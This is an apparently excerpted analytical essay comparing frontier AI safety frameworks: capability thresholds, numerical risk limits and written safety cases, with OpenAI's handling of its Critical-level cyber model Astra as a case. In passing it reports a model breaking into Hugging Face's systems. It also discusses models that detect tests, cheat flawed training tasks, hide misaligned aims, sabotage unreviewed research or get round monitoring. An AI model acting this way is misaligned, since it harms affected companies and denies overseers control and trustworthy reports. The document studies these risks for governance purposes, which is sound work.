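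In the post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research organisation GovAI welcomed the tracked levels because they start the process earlier. The writer criticised Google for not explaining how significant harm from weapons differs from severe harm, and also found the stealth level vague, although it is arguably the most important level to get right.

The first of Google's two critical levels for AI research has a different weakness. A model reaches it when it "has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress well above historical rates, so the acceleration has already happened by then. Google reasons that its own progress is a good measure because no outsider is likely to try harder than Google to speed up AI research with its models. That may be so, but the measure comes late when the danger is that progress is too fast. OpenAI at least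 pairs its measure of past speed with a sign that could appear earlier.

### The same capability under three sets of rules

All three companies have written rules for a model that helps people with modest skills or resources make biological or chemical weapons. The table uses Anthropic's policy as it stood in May 2025.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | The model significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain such a weapon and use it | The model gives such people meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known threat | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
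| Before public release | Safeguards that withstand intensive red-teaming | Safeguards against misuse that meet the "High" standard | A safety case and a finding that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| For internal use | Access controls and monitoring | No set safeguards against misuse | No finding on misuse safeguards |
| Security of the weights | ASL-3 security, which need not stop sophisticated insiders | "High" security controls | A standard that covers insiders and well-resourced groups other than states |

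The three companies could judge the same model differently. Anthropic and OpenAI ask how much the model helps a person. Google also asks how much harm would follow, so its staff have to judge how many people would try to cause it. A model that helped a few amateurs a great deal might cross Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but not Google's.

### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply its top level for the first time. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place. On 1 September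 it confirmed the Critical designation and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

Supporters of fixed commitments can take some encouragement from this, because OpenAI acted and told the public before it was sure. It said that meeting the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". But OpenAI also linked its two-week training pause to the break-in at Hugging Face, which a different model had carried out, so it might have paused without any framework.

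OpenAI also kept its promise only in part. It had said it would halt development until it had specified Critical safeguards, yet some work on Astra continued. The company could answer that it specified stricter controls at once and stopped any work that fell short of them. That is a fair reading of the clause, but it means OpenAI specified the safeguards after the condition that required them had probably been met.

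The evidence for release shows why the order matters. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection. But the framework sets no minimum refusal rate, so a reader can't tell whether 85% would have been enough or whether 95% should have been required.

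In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it apparently did not. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as under way. Two weeks later OpenAI was still judging Astra by the old thresholds, and as of early December it does not seem to have published a replacement.

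OpenAI's later publications cover some of the same topics. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, gave early guidelines for training runs and said the company was working on a framework to codify them. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes OpenAI's safeguards during research, internal use and release. Neither replaces the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach when it published its legal-compliance framework in May.

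OpenAI still favours thresholds in principle. On 30 November, its *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposed shared standards for the industry. One of them would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each successive threshold. In a short commentary with the same title, the education technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

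### Can anyone write the "then" in advance?

Downes's complaint is a blunt version of the main objection to this approach, which is that the conditions are vague and nobody can specify the right safeguards for a system that does not exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* shows how vague the conditions can be. OpenAI's High level for biology covers a model that enables novices to create a known threat, but it's unclear whether this means one novice in ten thousand or all of them. The cyber level refers to "automating" attacks, although a model might make human hackers far more dangerous long before it could replace them. OpenAI also promises that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but the post points out that this would describe adequate safeguards against any danger.

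Anthropic now accepts much of the objection. It found that listing specific controls for future levels of ability was "overly rigid", and it says it cannot yet specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

One reply is that an unclear threshold matters less if the developer takes precautions whenever it doubts that a model is below it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did it with Astra. OpenAI had already gone further by the end of 2025. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could be High risk. Under this policy nobody has to decide exactly how many novices are too many. But the company will sometimes restrict a harmless model, and if it treats every new model as dangerous, the threshold no longer helps it distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

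A developer can also promise a result and leave the method open. For example, it might promise that a small group of amateurs won't be able to get past its filters, without specifying what the filters are. Anthropic moved towards this approach in 2024. Such a promise goes out of date more slowly than a list of controls, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. An auditor can check whether two people must approve access to the weights, but has to rely on arguments to judge whether a determined group would fail to steal them. A company that relies on such arguments has moved partway towards safety cases.

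Supporters may also say that the wording will improve with practice. The wording on novices and known pathogens probably has, since testers can run trials with real people and the main safeguards already exist. The threshold for AI research has gone less well. Anthropic revised it again in July 2026 to address a case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so overall progress stays level. It decided that such a model would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. People who have worked on the definition for years still disagree about what they are trying to detect, and more careful drafting may not fix that.

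OpenAI's 2025 clause, under which work stops until someone has specified adequate safeguards, is probably the best answer to dangers of that kind. A company can adopt it without knowing what the future system will be like. But in August 2026 the company that had to stop also decided which safeguards were adequate, and it restarted its largest run three weeks after the first warning.

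## Second view: numerical limits on acceptable risk

When OpenAI restarted its largest training run in August 2026, its framework gave no figure for the risk the company would accept. Supporters of numerical limits want a developer's plan to start with that figure. The developer would then use it to work out which capabilities are dangerous, how well the safeguards have to perform and whether a model may go ahead.

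*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons for setting numerical limits on risk. Such a limit might say that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Because the limit refers directly to harm, it can't restrict a harmless ability, as a capability threshold can. It also allows different dangers to be compared in the same units. A company that measures both biological and cyber risk in expected deaths may find that its capability threshold for one allows ten times as much risk as its threshold for the other. Because the limit specifies a result, the developer is free to choose its safeguards. Setting the number in advance also makes it harder to loosen later, though it gives the company more reason to make its risk estimate come out low.

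### What other industries accept

In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries with two such limits require the risk in between to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the operator must keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

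Nuclear engineers also limit an event that comes before any harm to the public. Core damage frequency is the estimated number of times a year that a reactor's fuel would overheat and be seriously damaged, whether or not radiation then escapes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark is 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. An AI developer could similarly limit the chance that a terrorist group obtains a working biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues think that the chance of such an event is usually easier to estimate than deaths, but that an acceptable level is harder to decide.

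These figures are hard to interpret unless we know which dangers and what period they cover. The United States used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers of a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. A developer with separate limits of 1 in 10,000 for biological attacks, cyberattacks and sabotage by its own model would likewise accept a risk of about 3 in 10,000 overall. An annual limit would suit a company's business cycle, but it could miss a weapon that takes several years to build.

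### Working back from the limit

Heron's maker put the risk without safeguards at 1 in 500 a year, and gave no working. For misuse, the simplest version of the sum is:

**added events per year = attempts per year × rise in the chance of success × share of misuse that gets past the safeguards**

As an invented example, suppose that five groups a year try to cause a mass-casualty attack, and that a model other than Heron raises each group's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, from 1% to 1.2%. Without safeguards, the model adds 5 × 0.002 = 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century. Safeguards that stop 90% of misuse reduce this to 0.001 a year, or one in a thousand years. If the developer's limit is 0.0001 a year, the remaining risk is still ten times too high, and the safeguards have to stop 99% of misuse.

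The developer's estimates of the first two inputs will probably be wrong by more than a factor of ten. The table shows what happens to the same model, under the same limit, if they are wrong by a factor of ten.

| Attempts a year | Rise in chance of success | Added attacks a year without safeguards | Misuse the safeguards must stop | Result if they stop 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 points | 0.01 | 99% | Exactly at the limit |
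| 50 | 0.2 points | 0.1 | 99.9% | 10 times the limit |
| 0.5 | 0.2 points | 0.001 | 90% | A tenth of the limit |
| 50 | 2 points | 1 | 99.99% | 100 times the limit |
| 0.5 | 0.02 points | 0.0001 | None | A hundredth of the limit |

At one extreme, the developer could release the model with no safeguards. At the other, it would have to stop all but one in 10,000 attempts. Showing this with the usual 95% confidence would require about 30,000 realistic test attacks, all of them unsuccessful.

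The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed, but a model that makes an attack look easier may tempt more people to try. Suppose attempts double from five to ten a year while the chance of success rises from 1% to 1.2%, as before. The expected number of successful attacks then rises from 0.05 to 0.12 a year. That increase of 0.07 is seven times the 0.01 that the formula gives.

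### Turning the sum into a rule for testers

Testers can't repeat this exercise every time a model improves. In 2025 Siméon Campos and colleagues proposed a way to do most of it beforehand. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) summarises the proposal. The developer picks two measurable stand-ins, a key risk indicator for the level of risk, such as a score on a laboratory test, and a key control indicator for how well the safeguards work. If the risk indicator reaches a stated value, the control indicator must reach a stated value too. If it can't, the developer pauses work.

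This is an if-then commitment in which the developer must also use a model of the risk to show why the second value is high enough. In the invented example, a score of 60% on the laboratory test might correspond to a rise of 0.2 points in attackers' chances, and so require safeguards that stop 99% of misuse. If a score of 80% corresponded to a rise of 2 points, safeguards would have to stop 99.9%. With a rule like this, readers would have known whether Astra's refusal rate of 91.5% was good enough. The rule should also include a safety buffer.

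No company had come close to setting such limits by 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scoring follows the proposal by Campos, a co-author of the study, so the companies could fairly object that they had never agreed to be judged by these criteria. But anyone can check this result by reading the frameworks, which mostly use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining how to measure them.

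### xAI's two numbers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, did publish numerical conditions for release. They appeared in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025) in August of that year, and the company kept them in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) in December. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry benchmark. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test that gives a model a reason to lie, finds out separately what it believes, and compares the two.

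Neither number is a limit on risk. The answer rate is a control indicator that isn't tied to any stated level of risk. If it held for real attackers in the invented example, it would leave 0.01 × 1/20 = 0.0005 attacks a year, five times the limit. Real attackers also rephrase their questions. If each rewording had an independent 1-in-20 chance of working, someone who tried twenty would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. One answer is far from enough to build a weapon, which is a reason to model the whole route to harm. The honesty limit is even harder to defend. xAI said that lying might make a loss of control more likely, but it did not explain how a rate of 50% on this test, or any other rate, would translate into a probability of disaster.

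The limits also bound the company less than their wording suggested. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a new coding model, is dated six days after the August framework. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that this was no serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post points out that the framework made no exception for particular uses, though xAI's judgement about the product may be sensible.

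xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. It has no figure for the other condition, reporting only that the company's filter refuses "almost all direct requests" for restricted chemical and biological knowledge.

Neither limit still applies, because xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, omits both. Under a procedure modelled on the European Union's code of practice, the company now promises to estimate the probability and severity of each risk and to proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. It doesn't say how large a risk would be acceptable. The new procedure is closer to real risk assessment than the two benchmark scores were, but xAI has removed the only numbers outsiders could check.

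### Getting the inputs from experts

Deriving a test threshold from a risk limit requires estimating how much real-world risk a given test score implies. The most detailed attempt is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which contains nine models of attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, produced the work using a general method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025).

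Each model multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. The result is an expected annual loss in dollars. To get the chance of success, the team divided each attack into steps, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every one. Small improvements then add up quickly. If an attack has five steps and each works 80% of the time, a third of attempts succeed. If AI raises each step to 90%, the figure is 59%. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

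Two benchmarks provide the link to AI. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. The team chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. For each task, they asked experts, in effect, how likely a given step would be to succeed if the attackers had an AI system that could solve that task and all the easier ones. A developer can then use these answers to convert a new model's benchmark score into an estimate of the risk.

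The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on small firms and needed 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they were that the true value lay within the range. They then discussed their reasons at an online workshop run by people with strong forecasting records, and revised their answers afterwards. A computer repeatedly drew random values from one expert's ranges at a time and multiplied them, producing a spread of possible losses.

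For the other eight models, the team relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different experts. This makes the method affordable. But on the ransomware model, the only one estimated by both Claude and human experts, the humans put the increase in total risk far higher than Claude did, in places more than ten times as high. The human estimates also had problems. One expert estimated that AI would cut a quantity to a third of its starting value, apparently having overlooked what that value was.

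With the AI of late 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. It fell partly because the simulated experts thought that AI tools would sometimes hinder the attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average for purely arithmetical reasons. These two results show why Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

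The risk models have two other limits that matter to a developer. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, so they estimate inherent risk without safeguards. They also use a capability scale with an upper limit, and a model like Astra has probably gone beyond what either of its benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, can measure. When the team did its work, leading systems could solve about 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

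### What a Bayesian network adds

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose that developers use Bayesian networks to track risk as new evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities affect which others and probabilities attached to each. SaferAI's models already take this form.

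An invented example shows how the updating works. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model can write attack software as well as an expert. If it can, hackers' chance of success will rise by 2 percentage points, and if it can't, by 0.1 points. The expected rise is therefore 0.48 points. The model then passes a test that an expert-level model would pass 90% of the time and a weaker one 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is expert-level rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or 43%, and the expected rise in hackers' chance of success increases to 0.91 points. The risk estimate has nearly doubled, although the test hasn't settled whether the model is expert-level. Under a yes-or-no threshold, the developer would have had to declare whether the model had reached it.

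Analysts can also enter a serious attack into the network as a fact and see which causes become more likely. They can change one input at a time to see which matters most, and therefore where better data would be worth collecting.

Jackson and colleagues also suggest ways to check such a network when there is no record of disasters. One is to give it the information people had before a real incident and see whether it predicts the event. They mention a spying campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work for a Chinese state-sponsored group. Checking the network against real incidents is a better test than asking experts whether the diagram looks right, but a handful of incidents is weak evidence about attacks on a scale nobody has seen.

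The method takes a lot of upkeep, because someone has to revise both the structure of the network and the numbers in it as attackers change their methods. Some of the data are also suspect. For example, security companies publish much of what is known about phishing, and they have products to sell. Jackson and colleagues work through phishing as a case study but don't propose a limit. They say statistics can't determine where to draw the line, which is a question for society.

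### A doubtful number or a hidden one

The most common objection to numerical limits is that AI has no accident record to support them. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against relying on such limits. The relevant knowledge is also divided, since companies know what their models can do while governments know more about terrorists. Supporters can reply that aviation's limit also goes beyond its accident record. Engineers calculate a new aircraft's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, rather than flying it for a billion hours before approval. But they have tested those parts, and attackers deliberately look for ways around safeguards, which worn parts do not.

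A precise figure can also give a guess more authority than it deserves. A company that wants to release a model could choose the lower row of the table above whenever it had the option, and present the result as science. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them can steer the total, or having regulators check the figures. Even when the estimates are honest, the developer can choose how to summarise them. When SaferAI's human experts assessed ransomware, a few very high estimates pulled the average above at least three-quarters of the results. A model could therefore pass if the limit applied to the median but fail if it applied to the average. A developer should say in advance which one it will use.

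Numerical limits also raise the question of who has the right to set them. Most of the people who would die in an AI-assisted epidemic would not be customers of the company that accepted the risk, and they can't decline it. Other industries offer limited guidance, because most regulators seem to have copied their limits from one another. Many agree on 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual, but for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators have the best claim to set limits for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with limits in the meantime.

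The best reply to all three objections is that a developer that sets no numerical limit still accepts some level of risk. In the invented example, a company that releases its model with safeguards that stop 90% of misuse has accepted an extra 0.001 attacks a year, even if nobody there has calculated the figure. Stelling and colleagues point out that companies implicitly set their risk tolerance through the safeguards they choose, which makes that tolerance hard for outsiders to question. If the calculation is published, a critic can argue that five attempts a year is too low an estimate, or that the safeguards won't hold. This is a strong argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for making them decisive, because an estimate that is open to criticism can still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

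The approach also suits some dangers better than others. Ordinary cybercrime produces enough incidents for analysts to correct their estimates, but biological attacks are much rarer. For a misaligned model, it's hard to say what would count as an "attempt". Copies of the same model would probably share any hidden aim, so they would tend to go wrong together. The total risk would then depend largely on the probability that such an aim exists, and tests can place only a loose limit on that probability.

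Koessler and colleagues recommend a weaker version of this view, in which companies define risk limits, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates improve. That seems right for now, given how much SaferAI's human experts and simulated experts disagreed. Even without triggering an automatic stop, an estimate above the limit could require the company to run further tests, bring in outside evaluators, or notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release.

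## Third view: a written safety case for each decision

Fixed commitments and numerical limits both require a developer to choose the right test before it has seen the system. Supporters of safety cases doubt that anyone can do this for AI, so they would settle only the burden of proof in advance. Before each decision, the developer would have to argue in writing that going ahead is safe enough, and it would not go ahead if it couldn't make that case.

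Thresholds and safety cases can lead to different decisions when a model has an ability its makers did not expect. Suppose a new version of Heron is good at coordinating thousands of copies of itself, which none of the company's thresholds cover. Under those thresholds alone, the company is allowed to release the model. If a safety case is also required, the company must first explain why the ability is harmless or how the company will contain it. Someone still has to notice the ability, so requiring a safety case does not fix an incomplete list of threats.

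The practice comes from British industry. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal beginning to the nuclear industry in 1965. British regulators often set a safety goal and leave the operator to show how it will meet that goal. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case drawn in one standard diagram notation. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says governments should encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and should consider using them to check compliance with future rules.

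### The parts of a safety case

With its first set of safeguards, Heron's maker could not release the model to the public, because the remaining risk was 1 in 10,000 a year and its limit was 1 in 50,000. One alternative was to offer Heron only to vetted institutions. A very short safety case for that release might look like this, again with invented figures:

| Part | What it is | In Heron's case |
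|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement the developer has to support | For the next six months, offering Heron to vetted laboratories creates a risk of a mass-casualty attack below 1 in 50,000 a year |
| Context | The system, users and conditions that the claim covers | Heron runs behind its present filters on the maker's servers, for 3,000 named researchers at 200 laboratories |
| Argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim | A public release would create a risk of 1 in 10,000. If fewer than 1 in 5 would-be attackers can get an account, the risk falls below the limit |
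| Evidence | Test results and other data | Hired testers applied for accounts 300 times under false identities and failed every time |
| Possible defeaters | Facts that would break the argument | Laboratories share passwords, real attackers forge documents better than the testers do, or someone steals the weights |

After 300 failures in a row, the maker can be 95% confident that testers like these would succeed less than 1% of the time, which is well below 1 in 5. Even if real attackers were so much better that one in ten succeeded, the risk would be 1 in 100,000.

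The other defeaters need their own arguments. Anyone who stole the weights could use Heron without its filters, so the maker has to show that its security is good enough. The maker also has to consider the 3,000 researchers with legitimate accounts. It might argue that experts gain little from a model that is mainly good at teaching beginners, though this is more convincing about a professor than about a first-year student.

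Authors are most likely to skimp on the argument. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024), published by Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out a model case for a system that lacks dangerous hacking skills. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, is supported by evidence with no argument connecting the two. Heron's maker would make the same mistake if it reported the 300 failed applications without addressing the weakest point in its case, which is why a hired tester's failure is evidence that a determined terrorist would also fail.

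*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment. If Heron's maker draws the boundary around its own servers, nobody has to deal with shared passwords at the laboratories. The maker could also draw it too widely and have to answer for dangers it can't control.

### Four kinds of argument

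*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrates them with the question of how someone could be sure that a robber won't steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI system | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause the disaster even without restrictions | The system gains the ability |
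| Control | The robber is in jail | It might be able to, but outside measures would stop it | The system or a user gets round the measures |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause the disaster but reliably behaves well | The good behaviour is a pretence or breaks down in new situations |
| Deference | The head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety | A credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe | The adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

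To make an inability argument, testers list the ways in which an unrestricted model could lead to the disaster. They then design harmless "proxy tasks" that a model would have to manage if it could follow any of those routes. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it can't follow the routes either. This conclusion depends on several further claims:

- Fine-tuning, meaning extra training on worked examples of the tasks, would have brought out any hidden ability.
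- The model won't gain the ability later, through new software tools or further training.
- The testers are about as good at finding routes to harm as real attackers, or as the model itself.

The developer can make up for some doubt about these claims by showing a wide safety margin. For example, it might set the model a series of hacking tasks of increasing difficulty. If the model can't get beyond the second-easiest task, it is probably a long way from being able to carry out a real attack.

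Clymer and colleagues think this can be very strong evidence, but only until about the time AI becomes transformative. They reason that a system able to do half of the thinking work in a large economy, measured by economic value, would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, such as making enough money on the internet to keep itself running.

The inability argument has already failed for some models in cybersecurity. OpenAI put Astra at its Critical level, so it can't argue that the model is unable to hack. It has to argue that refusals, monitoring and limits on access will prevent the harm. OpenAI might still be able to use an inability argument for another danger, and a full safety case will often combine several kinds of argument.

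Outside measures are enough only while people can tell whether they are working. Suppose a much later model, Heron 5, writes thousands of pages of specialised research a day, including designs for its own successor. The maker's staff can read only a small fraction, and few of them would recognise a well-hidden act of sabotage. The maker then needs some reason to think Heron 5 would not attempt sabotage, and this claim about trustworthiness is much harder to support than a claim about ability.

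Deference is meant for systems too complicated for people to assess at all. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought no AI system was close to credible enough to defer to. The argument also relies on trustworthiness, since someone has to establish that the adviser is honest without taking its word for it. An older model that people understand well might qualify as the adviser, but a copy of the model under review would not.

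As AI becomes more capable, developers have to rely on weaker evidence about more serious dangers. They would face this problem under any plan, but writing a safety case at least requires them to state which kind of argument they are relying on, so readers can see when that changes.

### What OpenAI and Google ask for

On 28 September 2026, after a summer in which one of its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in training. The company believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese business journalist 卜 noted in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that the guidelines also apply to starting a run.

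The case has to cover three technical subjects, the first of which is alignment training. Staff and automated tools review the training data and adjust the graders that score the model's answers. AI agents look for flawed training tasks and repair them, so that a model can't get a high score by cheating. Researchers also track whether the model detects when it is being tested and changes its behaviour to suit the test.

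The second subject is containment. OpenAI wants several layers of security around both the sandboxes and the research systems that host them, with red-teamers constantly looking for weaknesses. It also wants tamper-proof records of what agents did in training, in evaluations and in internal use. The third is monitoring good enough to catch known kinds of misaligned behaviour, with a deadline for responding to urgent alerts. All this suggests that OpenAI no longer expects to rely on a model's inability to do harm in these runs, and is planning for models that could do harm if their training or containment went wrong.

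According to 卜, the review works like this:

1. The training team completes the safety case.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team responds to the report.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
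5. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
6. If a new problem could invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company puts into effect a plan to pause every affected run.

The individual veto prevents two optimistic reviewers from outvoting a worried one. The automatic pause stops a run if the team does nothing, so a busy or reluctant team can't let a dangerous run continue simply by not acting. This is still a modest protection, because someone can acknowledge an alert without solving the problem.

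OpenAI also wants the managers in charge of a run to answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, as IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports. Staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's work. If Heron graded Heron 2's answers and Heron's maker later found Heron was misaligned, the maker could identify which grades to throw out.

Internal oversight bodies, including the company's Safety and Security Committee, are to receive the safety cases, and auditors are to have enough access to check them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would assess its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;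 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot looked much more restrictive. Assessors who can't examine the data behind a safety case can check little more than its logic.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because complexity emerges at each new level of ability. For now it is asking for good documentation, which it hopes will one day amount to a real safety case.

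Google ties its safety cases to critical capability levels. A model that reaches one of these levels must pass a safeguard review, which includes the safety case, before release. For the levels in AI research, the model must also pass this review before high-risk internal use. If monitoring after release leads to a material change in the safety case, the revised case goes back for review.

Google does not require a safety case for further training, or for models at its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Google could therefore use a model for sensitive internal work after only a risk assessment, even if the model could get round basic oversight. A careful argument would be most useful at this level, because this is where Google starts to worry about misalignment and where a list of test results is least convincing. Google may think a lighter process suits a smaller risk.

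### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and Habli study the safety of autonomous systems at the University of York, and Morgan works at its law school. They think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Aircraft engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the aircraft is retired. They consider the aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout that process, and test flights are only one step in showing that it is safe. AI researchers have mostly described cases that a developer writes after training, in which the developer argues that the system is safe because tests found nothing bad.

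If Heron's maker followed the engineers' advice, it would begin before training by considering whether to remove some material on pathogens from the data. It would keep a hazard log, a running list of known dangers, what is being done about each, and by whom. After training Heron to refuse dangerous requests, it would record the remaining risk and add further protection. A named "risk owner" would then decide whether to accept the risk that was left. If a user got past the filters six months later, the maker would update the log and the safety case together.

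A company that writes its case only at the end risks what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to justify a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also object to proposals for a separate case for each stage, such as pretraining, because the stages affect each other. For example, the more Heron learns about pathogens from its training data, the more its maker has to rely on the filters.

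They also ask who decides which dangers belong in the case. Clymer and colleagues focus on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. But if training has given a model the wrong goal, an engineer would call that a hazard whether or not anyone could trace a path from it to thousands of deaths.

Feakins and colleagues count the habits of the whole organisation as part of the evidence, and think these matter more as systems become more capable. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, seems to agree. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants.

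OpenAI's guidelines address some of these objections. They cover choices about training data, continue to apply during the run, and include steps to take when new facts undermine the case. But a case for one training run is still incomplete unless someone connects it to the decisions on internal use and release.

The engineers' methods are less helpful for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that if a disaster could end humanity, its severity seems infinite. They respond by applying the "as low as reasonably practicable" rule. But if the harm counts as infinite, no precaution is too expensive, and the developer can never go ahead. Someone first has to set the largest tolerable chance of such a disaster, as supporters of numerical limits ask.

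Long, a doctoral student among the York safety engineers, doubts that their methods carry over easily to AI. Engineers usually argue that a product is safe under stated conditions and when used as intended. Neither restriction fits a general-purpose model, which people use for almost anything, sometimes to attack others. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

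### Does a dissenting report correct the bias?

People who try to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned in 2011 that safety arguments often leave out important dangers and that reviewers may not notice. Charles Haddon-Cave reached a similar view in 2009 after investigating the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that killed fourteen people. He proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that reviewers would focus on what could go wrong.

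Clymer and colleagues would use both safety cases and risk cases. Independent experts would write a risk case against the system, the two sides would argue over several rounds, partly in person, and the regulator would then decide. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's experience deserves some weight, but neither point shows that using both would work badly for AI, where the system under review might be misleading its testers.

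The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects", meaning their influence on how people think. As Feakins and colleagues report, he would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* suggests that the effects are mixed, since people writing a safety case may reason towards the answer they want but also have to set out their assumptions. It quotes Joshua Clymer, who expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases made him notice faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in 10,000 tests. If the model has a million conversations a day, the fault will occur about ten times a day.

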